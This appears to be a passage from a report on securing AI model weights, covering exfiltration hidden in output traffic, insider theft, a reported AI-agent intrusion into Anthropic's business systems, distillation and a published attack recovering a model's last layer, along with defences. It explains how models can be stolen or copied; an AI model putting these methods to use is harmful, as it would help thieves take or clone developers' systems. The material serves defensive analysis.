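The owner can set a tight limit on outgoing traffic because a language model's replies are tiny. If 100,000 people are each receiving about 50 tokens, or 200 bytes, a second, the whole service sends out 160 megabits of text a second. A thief who hid a terabyte of weights in this traffic would need 58 days if the theft added 1% to it, and six days if it added 10%. A limit on total traffic is therefore not enough, and the owner also has to watch for small, steady increases.

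A software limit on a connection's data rate can fail if an attacker finds a flaw in the software. RAND's report suggests limiting the rate physically, so that the link cannot carry more even if the attacker fully controls the computers at each end. A physical limit doesn't help if the developer keeps other copies of the weights where connections are faster, and the report also recommends gathering all copies in a few closely watched systems.

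### Insiders and break-ins

An employee with permission to use the weights doesn't need a zero-day to steal them, and a disk that fits in a pocket holds more than a terabyte. The defences are old ones: giving few people access, requiring a second person's approval, keeping records, and banning portable storage near the machines. Finding more software flaws doesn't affect any of these defences.

The security start-up Cathedral said that in October 2026 its AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not reached weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. No public evidence indicates that the agents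 tried to reach the weights, so the episode is better evidence of the speed of AI agents and the weakness of outside suppliers than of the strength of Anthropic's inner defences.

In the other case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. A recorded conversation is easy to carry out of a building, and if it covers how the company trains its models, it could help a rival build an equal model without stealing any weights.

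### Copying a model through its replies

A rival can also learn from a hosted model without breaking in. In *distillation*, a company sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes, 1/250 of the terabyte in the example. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the service has to send answers to its users.

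On 23 April 2026, a White House memorandum accused foreign companies of distilling American models on a large scale. It said the copies cost far less and look comparable on selected benchmarks, but don't match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Distillation doesn't have to limit how capable a copy becomes, because its developer can train it further on practice tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

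Distillation copies a model's behaviour without its weights, but the model's replies can also reveal a little about the weights themselves. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of a few thousand numbers into a score for every possible next token, often 100,000 or more. Someone who collects enough of these score lists can work out the length of the internal list and recover the last layer almost exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and other researchers did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20. They recovered only a small part of each model, far too little to run it, and OpenAI changed its service afterwards.

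A provider can slow distillation by limiting accounts, watching for unusual patterns of questions and showing less of the model's reasoning. It can also withhold the behaviour it most wants to protect, since a copier can't learn to write exploits from a model that won't write them. Companies in China had no authorised access to Mythos Preview, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly equalled it a few months later, which suggests that Z.ai's own training could supply much of the skill without a copy of the original.
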